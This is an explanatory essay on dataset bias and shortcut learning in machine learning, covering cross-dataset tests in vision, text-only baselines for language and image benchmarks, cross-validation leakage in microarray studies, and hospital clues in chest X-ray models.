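Both columns average over the same six test sets, so differences in test set difficulty don't explain the drop. Gwern is more optimistic, noting that ImageNet's car classifier fell only from 57 to 36 on PASCAL and that no classifier fell to nearly zero. But the floor is 5, and some classifiers came close to it. The one trained on Caltech 101 scored 96.9 on its own test set and 7.5 on SUN09, a dataset of whole scenes. Caltech 101 was an extreme case, and Torralba and Efros thought the field should have retired it long before. Without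 it and MSRC, another very easy dataset, the average for classifying cars still falls from 38.7 to 22.6. Gwern is right that some of what the classifiers learned transferred to other datasets, but a good deal of it did not.

Torralba and Efros suggested four kinds of bias that could explain the drop:

- Selection bias comes from the choice of pictures, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
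- Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. Almost every mug in Google's image search had its handle on the right.
- Label bias arises because people name things differently, so that one dataset's "grass" is another's "lawn".
- Negative set bias concerns the pictures that do not show the object. Boats are nearly always on water, so a classifier that has never seen an empty lake can pass by recognising water.

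Torralba and Efros thought bias in a dataset's negative examples, the images without the target object, got the least attention. They tested for it by adding other datasets' "not a car" examples to each test set. Detection scores fell by 16 to 20% on three of the six datasets. ImageNet's score did not fall, probably because its negative examples were already varied.

Torralba and Efros were most alarmed that "virtually no papers" trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. They offered to publish their code, and advised anyone building a new dataset to run these tests at the start rather than discover the faults years later. On the project's web page, they asked for examples of published work that tested across datasets, and reported "a few heroic efforts". Yet vision researchers knew that each dataset had its own look. When Torralba and Efros showed colleagues three typical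 pictures from each of the twelve datasets, most matched more than 75% of them correctly. At the conference where they presented the paper, Lana Lazebnik, another of the thirteen authors from 2006, won this matching game with a perfect score.

### More data

Datasets did get bigger. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) describe the large collections of the following decade as a response to Torralba and Efros. These collections include YFCC, with 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and DataComp, with a billion from across the web. Liu and He also describe another motive, which was stronger. Soon after 2012, researchers found that a neural network trained on ImageNet could be adapted to many other tasks. Large, varied datasets therefore raised scores nearly everywhere, and people would probably have built them even without a warning about bias.

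Torralba and Efros had not expected more data to be an easy fix. They estimated that a LabelMe picture of a car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL picture for doing well on PASCAL. A researcher with 1,250 PASCAL pictures of cars would have needed some 50,000 from LabelMe for a modest improvement. They described the value of existing datasets for real-world use as "better than nothing, but not by much". That judgment soon proved much too pessimistic for ImageNet, one of those datasets.

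Another line of research, domain adaptation, tries to carry a model over from one dataset to another. Some methods build the naming game into training. One part of the system learns to tell which dataset an image came from, while the rest learns to describe images so that the first part can't tell. Research on domain adaptation had begun before 2011, and Torralba and Efros disliked its premise that each dataset was a separate "domain", since all of them were supposed to represent the same world. It also addresses a different question from theirs. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) points out that domain adaptation methods use images from the target dataset, so a good result does not show how a model would do on a dataset it had not been prepared for.

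A million varied photographs also did not ensure that networks used the intended clues. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who later defined shortcuts, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to identify the object by its texture, while people tended to use its shape.

This "texture bias" became a standard finding, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment was lopsided. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photographs and removed one kind of clue at a time. When they smoothed away the texture, a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures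 into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up outlines, the network kept 28%, compared with 76% for people and 62% for a network of the same design with more modern training.

The smoothing left about half of the texture by the researchers' own measures, so 80% probably understates how much the network relied on texture. But a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on the shuffled pictures, and this one did not, so "texture bias" may well be the wrong name. The wider warning still holds, because the network failed on pictures that most people could recognise.

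### The naming game with modern datasets

Liu and He repeated the dataset-naming game with YFCC, DataComp and CC, a collection of 12 million captioned pictures from the internet. They trained a network on a million pictures from each, and it correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with 7,000 parameters, instead of the usual tens of millions, scored 72.4%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three artificial datasets. Networks could memorise which dataset each picture belonged to if there were few enough pictures, but they did no better than guessing on new ones.

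The two scores are not comparable and so do not show that dataset bias had become worse since 2011. The later game had three options instead of twelve, and the networks were far more powerful. More importantly, the game measures how much datasets differ from each other, not how much they differ from the world. A model can recognise dogs equally well in two collections that are easy to tell apart. Nobody can tell the three random parts of YFCC from one another, even though all three share whatever is peculiar to Flickr.

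Liu and He tested directly whether training on one collection harms performance on others. Their collections have no labels in common, so they used a substitute task that needs none, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error, though some of the gaps were tiny. On pictures from DataComp, the network trained on DataComp had an error of 1.772, compared with 1.787 for one trained on LAION, which draws on the same crawl of the web, and 2.668 for one trained on Flickr pictures. A network trained on an equal mixture of six collections, with no more pictures in total, had the lowest average error, which supports the old advice to gather data from several sources.

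*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) examined which clues the networks were using. When Zeng and colleagues replaced each picture with a patch of its average colour, a network could still identify the source 48.5% of the time, mainly because the Flickr pictures are darker. Fredkin suspected more or less the same of the tank photographs. The pictures also differ in subject, with more outdoor scenes in Flickr and more digital graphics in DataComp. When one model described each picture in words, a second model could identify the source from the description alone in 64 to 66% of cases.

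Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that much of the 84.7% comes from the size of the original files. Many of DataComp's pictures are about 100 pixels across, while many of CC's are around 640. Researchers resize all the pictures to a common size before training, but resizing leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the naming game and then showed them computer-generated patterns that depicted nothing. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of the 100-pixel patterns to DataComp, and about half of the 640-pixel ones to CC. When the researchers shrank all the real pictures to half the usual size and enlarged them again, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%.

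Saleknia and Sabokrou then had an algorithm sort the pictures into three groups by content, without telling it about the datasets. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, and they concluded that the collections differ far less in content than earlier work suggested. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a sorting algorithm follows the largest differences, which need not be the ones between datasets, and file size can hardly explain how a model names the source from a written description. Still, they showed that the naming game had the fault it was meant to expose. Liu and He had blurred the pictures and altered their colours to rule out superficial clues, but the networks scored well partly by using one that nobody had thought of.

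### Testing across datasets in 2026

Saleknia and Sabokrou list studies that apply the naming game to brain scans, number plates and driving scenes, and *Faces of Fairness* (2025) applies it to photographs of facial expressions. Researchers have also built benchmarks for changed conditions, with blurred or noisy images, or pictures from other places and years. One group re-created ImageNet's test set from scratch.

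Ordinary practice has changed less. In January 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that researchers still typically develop and compare object detectors within a single dataset. They trained the same kind of detector on each of four datasets and tested it on all four, counting only the categories shared by the training and test datasets. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 when the detector was tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.12 when it was tested on the others. This is a proportionally larger fall than in 2011, although two of the four datasets contain only driving scenes, which makes the change of setting greater.

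Torralba and Efros were right that scores would not carry over, but they underestimated the value of the datasets. Their field adopted the remedy of more data much more readily than the practice of testing on somebody else's dataset. One likely reason is that more data gives researchers a higher score to publish, while such a test usually gives them a lower one. Vision researchers were capable of making a test compulsory. Torralba and Efros observed in 2011 that it had become virtually impossible to publish a recognition paper at the field's leading conference without benchmark results, which had not been true a few years earlier. Fifteen years later, researchers were still not expected to report results on a second dataset.

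## Language and image tests that can be passed without the evidence

A blind baseline is a model tested without the evidence the test is meant to require, such as the background-only classifier of Ponce and colleagues. It can be run with the test alone, while checking a model on someone else's dataset, as Torralba and Efros recommended, requires a second dataset with matching labels. If the blind baseline does much better than chance, some of the questions can be answered from other clues, so a high score from a model given the full question does not prove that it used the evidence.

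Natural language inference, a standard test for language software, gives a simple example. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). SNLI, a dataset from 2015, contains about 570,000 such pairs. To build it, researchers at Stanford University showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind.

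*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an example whose caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The label is easy to guess without seeing the caption. People seldom describe a scene by what is missing from it, so "not" suggests that the worker was denying something in a caption.

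Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how much a single word gives away. For a word w and a label l they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of second sentences containing w that have the label l. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so an uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, because all 52 sentences containing it were contradictions. "No" scored 0.84. "Sleeping" scored 0.88, since a worker can contradict a caption about almost any activity by putting the person to sleep. Each of these words is fairly rare, but a classifier can combine many of them.

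### Questions about photographs

Researchers ran blind baselines early in visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the main dataset, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. The models it tested did not do much better than a blind model, which received only the question.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, examined how models that answer questions about pictures use those pictures. They took 263 questions, each of which had been asked about at least 25 different pictures. For 56% of these questions, a standard model gave the same answer for at least half of the pictures. Across the whole dataset, the model's answer had stopped changing by halfway through the question in 40% of cases. Part of the reason was that workers had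 looked at the picture while writing their questions. They asked "What covers the ground?" when snow covered it, so "snow" was likely to be right.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues listed more of these clues in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A model that said "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on them.

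Goyal and colleagues balanced the dataset one question at a time, because if they had only made all answers equally common across the dataset, a model could still have chosen the answer that usually goes with a particular question. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given only the question must answer the same way for both pictures, so it gets at most one right. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, partly because some alternatives are rarely photographed, such as a banana that is not yellow.

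On the balanced pictures, a question-only model's accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and that of the 2016 VQA competition winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Retraining on the balanced dataset, which was about twice as large, raised the winner to 59.1% and the question-only model to 43.0%. The winner, which also saw the picture, now led by 16 points, compared with 12 on the original dataset, a modest improvement for so much work.

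The field acted on this warning quickly. Less than two years after the first version of VQA appeared, the balanced dataset became the second version and the competition adopted it. It probably helped that Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, who had worked on the original dataset, also co-wrote both of the later papers. They could repair the benchmark everyone used, while Torralba and Efros had to persuade the users of a dozen different datasets.

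### The second sentence alone

In language inference, the blind baseline took longer to be published. For a Stanford course project, *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman tried to improve SNLI scores by adding the original photographs. To see what each input contributed, they also trained models on the second sentence alone. They expected about 33% accuracy, but two models scored 62.1% and 64.6%. A model trained only on the first sentence, the photograph's caption, did score 33%, because each caption appears with all three labels.

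The students described this as a weakness of the dataset but did not publish it. Christopher Potts, who had helped build SNLI, dates the project to 2016 in his slides for the same course, *Natural Language Inference* (2020), and credits Leonid Keselman with the observation. Poliak and colleagues also credit the project in a footnote, calling it an independent discovery.

Other researchers had come close to the same finding. Poliak and colleagues mention Bill MacCartney's 2009 thesis, which used a simple word-based model to gauge the difficulty of earlier inference tests, and a 2017 paper by Rachel Rudinger and others on stereotypes in the sentences that SNLI's workers wrote. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that negation predicted the labels in another inference dataset. In 2017, a model that ignored the story had also beaten every other system at choosing the right ending for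 a short story.

In 2018, three groups independently published blind baselines for language inference. Gururangan and colleagues took an off-the-shelf classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly from the second sentence alone. Its accuracy was 53.9% on MultiNLI, a newer dataset with more varied sources, including fiction and telephone calls. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on either dataset.

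The clues came from how workers saved effort. Many wrote an entailment by deleting words from the caption and a neutral sentence by adding a reason or purpose, so short sentences tended to be entailments and long ones neutral. The instructions may also have contributed, since their one example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailments.

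Gururangan and colleagues then checked how much the leading models depended on such clues. They divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their blind classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, which seems right, but 72.7% is still well above guessing. On every hard pair, the clues the blind classifier had learned favoured a wrong label, so the model must often have been using the first sentence.

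Poliak and colleagues tested a blind model, which saw only the second sentence of each pair, on ten datasets. It beat guessing the most common label on six of them and did no better on the other four. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result from a model that saw both sentences was 80.6%. Some of the clues had nothing to do with what the sentences meant. One dataset had false pairs made by automatically replacing a word, which produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the road the system works". A model could do fairly well on it by treating bad grammar as a sign that the second sentence did not follow from the first.

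Poliak and colleagues asked researchers to compare every new model with a version given only the second sentence. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting the easy pairs would not have been enough. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in the other two groups, where it becomes a new clue.

A replacement, Adversarial NLI (2019), followed within about a year, with some 163,000 pairs. Potts describes it as a direct response to these findings. Workers wrote a second sentence, saw whether a leading model labelled it correctly, and tried again if it did. The test set contains only pairs that the model labelled incorrectly. The blind baseline also remains in use as a tool. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a model that sees only the second sentence in its method for making models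 less dependent on clues.

### When the clue points the wrong way

A blind baseline shows that a model could pass using clues alone, but not that a model given the full question relies on them. It also misses any clue in the relation between the question's two parts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied one such clue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from it. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs fit this rule and 261 break it.

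McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, all with this overlap. In half of them the second sentence follows from the first. In the other half it does not, as with "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". They named the test set HANS and gave it to four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four were nearly always right when the second sentence followed. When it did not, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and the object.

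Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the test, so it was not unreasonably difficult. Online workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, so they were not following the models' rule.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds, about 8% of the original number, to the training data. Nearly all the failures disappeared. BERT's score on the ordinary MultiNLI test only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, so it gave almost no sign that the model had largely stopped relying on shared words. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT sometimes did well on them and sometimes failed completely.

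### Knowledge and clues

By the mid-2020s, large language models could accept images as well as text, and researchers tested them on much harder material. MMMU, for example, consists of college-level questions with images. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the images and gave the multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered 52.3% of them correctly.

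Not all of this is a fault in the test. An educated person can answer some questions about a picture without seeing it, and a good student rules out impossible options before studying the diagram. Poliak and colleagues had found the same problem in 2018. One of their datasets contained the sentence "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can reject without reading what came before it. They called using such background knowledge "not strictly wrong", but wanted researchers to know which questions allowed it.

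Potts makes a similar concession about negation. Negation is people's best way of contradicting each other, so a model that associates "not" with contradiction has learned something true about language. Potts still counts the association as a fault in the dataset, because someone could build another dataset in which negation was associated with the other labels, and people would not find it confusing. Unlike a shortcut, legitimate knowledge would carry over to that dataset.

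Brown and colleagues found a way to measure how much patterns in a benchmark can raise a text-only model's score. They divide the benchmark's questions at random into five parts, train the model on the questions and correct answers in four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested every question, then compare the result with the same model's score before the training. Both scores include what the model already knew, so the increase should come from patterns in the benchmark itself. The paper's title is deliberately provocative, but the procedure is meant for designers checking a benchmark before release.

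The text-only model was Qwen2-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the benchmark's other questions |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about filmed rooms, and CV-Bench both use questions generated from templates, and the answers in both followed strong patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions had the answer "2", which Goyal and colleagues had found to be a common answer in VQA nine years earlier. When CV-Bench asked which of two objects was closer, books were the correct answer in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase was correct in none of 42.

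The model learned almost nothing from MMMU, so Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's 52.3% mostly to knowledge. That is plausible, but their method cannot exclude contamination, since a model whose original training data included the questions would produce the same result. The finding also depends somewhat on the scoring. The table's MMMU figures are the average probability that the model gave to the correct option, but the share of questions on which its top choice was correct rose by 5.4 points.

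An ordinary blind test would have missed some of these patterns. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained text-only model scored 25.5, about the same as on MMStar, whose designers had chosen questions that need the image. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. The patterns also make progress look larger than it is. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 extra questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points. Its score without the video rose by 18.8, so most of the apparent gain in spatial reasoning did not depend on the video.

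They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with the most predictable answers. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing as many questions at random left it unchanged. But they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the shorter test no longer covers quite the same skills.

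Human judgment can also separate knowledge from clues. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, including MMMU, by whether a person can answer from the text alone, the image alone, either, or only both together. Zhang and colleagues use these labels to check a statistical method that sorts questions automatically. They also explain why neither a question's content nor the models' answers are enough on their own to classify it. A question about the colour of a sidewalk needs the photograph, but a model that guesses "gray" will usually be right.

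### Blind tests in 2026

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, covers 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times without the image. They averaged 51.2% on MMMU, close to GPT-4o's result, and 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams. Yuan and colleagues removed the 9,465 questions (40.7%) that the models got right more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions.

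That percentage probably overstates the fault. Yuan and colleagues attribute blind success to both world knowledge and wording that gives the answer away, and their filter doesn't distinguish between the two. The filter also removes some lucky guesses. If most of the models favour the same option without the evidence, they will sometimes all be right by chance.

They also removed questions that nearly every model could answer with the image and questions with faulty answers or scoring. Only 15.7% of MMMU survived all three filters, compared with 96% of ZeroBench, a very difficult visual test. The 27 models they compared scored 20.3% lower on the remaining questions but finished in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A buyer who only wanted to know which model was best would therefore have lost little by using the original benchmarks, but they could have badly misled someone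 who took a high score as proof that a model can read diagrams.

Brown and colleagues call the blind test "the usual safeguard" for image benchmarks, and several designers now build it in. MMMU-Pro, a revision of MMMU, leaves out questions that at least three of four text-only models could answer. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) make the blind test their central check in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* They took 540 images from public benchmarks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Without the images, six open models answered 1 to 9% of the new questions correctly. On the original questions, the same models scored 40 to 69% with the images and 5 to 9% without them.

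Those blind scores are far lower than the ones in MMGist, although both projects drew on some of the same benchmarks. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Singla and colleagues' models were probably writing their own answers or declining to guess. Removing the options is also a good way to stop models from answering by elimination. A question that depends on the image can still have a wrong answer key. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers to the new questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone.

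Other designers filter for difficulty instead. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), a Korean counterpart to MMMU, started from about 68,000 exam questions and discarded those that any of four models could answer when given the image. This makes a test harder but does not show whether the remaining 3,466 questions need the image.

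## Medical prediction: leaked data and clues from the hospital

Around 2000, cancer researchers began using DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. They hoped a program could learn to diagnose tumours from these measurements, and the first results were remarkably good. One group reported a rule that distinguished two kinds of leukaemia without error, using only two genes.

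Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that error rates like this were too low. A typical study had between 10 and 100 samples, too few to set some aside as a test set, so researchers used cross-validation. They split the data into parts, say tenths, tested a rule on each part after training it on the rest, and averaged the errors. Brown and colleagues later did the same with benchmark questions.

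Cross-validation is sound as long as the held-out samples have no influence on the rule. But several groups had first used all their samples to pick the most promising genes, and had cross-validated only the later steps. The test patients' diagnoses had therefore already influenced the choice of genes. This is leakage, because a doctor applying the rule to a new patient could not have used that patient's diagnosis to pick the genes.

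### A test that random numbers can pass

The standard illustration comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. The example has 50 imaginary patients, 25 in each of two classes, and 5,000 predictors that are all random numbers. Because the predictors are unrelated to the classes, any rule will be wrong about 50% of the time on new patients.

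The first step is to calculate each predictor's correlation with the class across all 50 patients and keep the 100 strongest. The true correlations are all zero, but with 50 patients the measured ones vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14. The 100 strongest are the top 2% of 5,000, and all exceed about 0.33 in absolute value. For a predictor at that threshold, the averages of the two classes differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation, more than Cohen's medium effect.

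The second step is to build a classifier on those 100 predictors. The textbook's classifier gives each patient the class of the most similar other patient. A single predictor with a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation separates the classes poorly, but a hundred such chance differences together separate these 50 patients almost completely.

The third step is to cross-validate the classifier by holding back five patients and classifying them by comparison with the other 45. The 100 predictors were chosen partly because they matched these five patients' classes, so the five do not test the classifier as new patients would. The average cross-validation error is about 3%, while the true error is 50%.

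The correct procedure is to hold back the five patients first and choose the 100 best predictors using only the other 45. The chosen predictors will fit those 45 patients just as well, but they have no relation to the five, so the error is close to 50%. The selection has to be redone from scratch in every round. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* teaches the two procedures as the right and wrong ways to cross-validate, and slides from the University of Michigan use the same 50 samples and 5,000 predictors.

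Under the textbook's one exception, researchers may first discard predictors by a rule that ignores the classes, such as keeping the 1,000 that vary most between patients. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes even that, so statisticians were still working out the details long after the main point was clear.

Ambroise and McLachlan had run a similar test on real measurements from 62 colon tissue samples. They randomly shuffled the "tumour" and "normal" labels 20 times, so that the genes could not predict them. The faulty procedure gave an average error near zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The correct procedure gave 40 to 45%.

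With the true labels, the fault distorted the results much less. Correcting it raised one published method's error from 6.5% to about 15% on the colon samples and from zero to about 5% on the leukaemia samples. The genes did contain information about the disease, but the early studies had exaggerated how much. Nobody could tell from a low error rate alone whether a study had found real information, as in the leukaemia data, or none, as with the shuffled labels.

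### Well known and still common

The remedy was known before 2002. Ambroise and McLachlan cited McLachlan's own 1992 textbook for it, and a few groups had already applied it to gene selection. In January 2003, Simon, Radmacher and colleagues, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, took up the subject in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, published in a journal that cancer researchers read. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a later paper on gene selection, credits both that article and Ambroise and McLachlan with describing the most severe form of the bias. In 2006, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* called the bias "a well known phenomenon" and listed nine publications that still had it.

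Richard Simon, the lead author of the 2003 article, then helped to count the mistakes. Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, examined 42 studies from 2004 that related gene activity to patients' survival, relapse or response to treatment. Half had at least one of three basic flaws. Thirteen studies had cross-validated a prediction rule, and in 12 of them the test patients' outcomes had influenced the rule before it was tested.

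Fifteen studies in the audit, from the same field, year and journals, had used a separate test set instead, and none of those had leaked outcomes. With a separate test set, the training and test patients are different people, so it is hard to use the wrong group by accident. In cross-validation, every patient belongs to both groups at different times. So the 12 faulty studies probably reflect confusion more than a wish for good results, though good results would have given nobody a reason to look for the mistake.

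Some of the studies from 2004 must have been under way before the warnings appeared, which partly excuses them but not the field's later work. Jyothi Subramanian and Simon reviewed 16 studies of gene activity and survival in lung cancer, published between 2002 and 2009, and again found serious problems in design and analysis, as ecancer reported in *Gene expression based prognostic signatures in lung cancer not ready for clinical use* (2010). Dupuy and Simon had by then published a checklist of 40 dos and don'ts. Three of the don'ts cover the mistake in the textbook example, and one carries the comment "Invalid although commonly done".

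### Pneumonia and the hospital

Correct cross-validation would not have helped with the next problem. In 2017, researchers at Stanford presented CheXNet, a neural network that they said could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. They trained and tested it on X-rays from one hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the network and tested it elsewhere. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had X-rays in both the training and test data. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without.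 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other, as Torralba and Efros would have expected. More strangely, a network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on their combined test X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's X-rays separately. It can't have been better at finding pneumonia in the combined set than in either hospital's X-rays alone.

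The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's data, where 34.2% of X-rays had the label, than in the NIH's, where 1.2% did. As a result, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.861.

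A network can follow such a rule only if it can tell where an X-ray comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The task is the same as in the dataset-naming game, except that the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia, while a photograph's collection is little help in predicting whether it shows a car.

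One clue was a small metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell X-rays taken on portable machines in the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the pictures.

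Zech and colleagues also tested whether the pneumonia network was recognising the hospital, since being able to do so did not prove that it did. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixture and 0.641 in Indiana. The only thing that had changed was how well the hospital predicted pneumonia, and the network's score rose on the mixture and fell in Indiana.

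The study has weak points. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain. Only three of the five main comparisons between home and outside performance showed a significant fall. A program labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia whenever a report mentioned it as a possibility, which may explain part of the high rate there. The network trained on both hospitals also scored highest of the three networks in Indiana, so pooling the data may well have made it better at detecting pneumonia, even though pooling inflated its home score by much more.

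Zech and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously checked whether such networks worked on X-rays from other hospitals. They also described a fault that testing at another hospital would not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that relies on tubes to identify collapsed lungs might pass a test at every hospital and still miss patients who need a tube but have not yet been given one.

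### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic started a little over a year after Zech and colleagues published their results. Tests for the virus were scarce in some places, and hundreds of research groups tried to detect the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). Many reported accuracies well above 90%.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset that several of these groups had used. The images with COVID-19 came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from websites and figures in scientific articles. The images without it were the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. The source of an X-ray had been a strong clue to the diagnosis at Mount Sinai and the NIH, but here it was a perfect one, so any difference between the two collections distinguished images with COVID-19 from those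 without it.

Networks trained on these images did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether the Spanish cases were simply harder, since articles tend to print X-rays that show the disease clearly, while a patient with a positive virus test may have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models had the same gap.

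To find the clues, they first mapped which parts of each image influenced the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the picture, and arrows that authors had drawn on their figures. They then trained a second kind of network to alter an X-ray until it looked as if it belonged to the other group. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the borders.

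Such maps are easy to overinterpret, so DeGrave and colleagues also changed the images by hand. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with the marker from the positive image and fell with the marker from the negative one, and they changed more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

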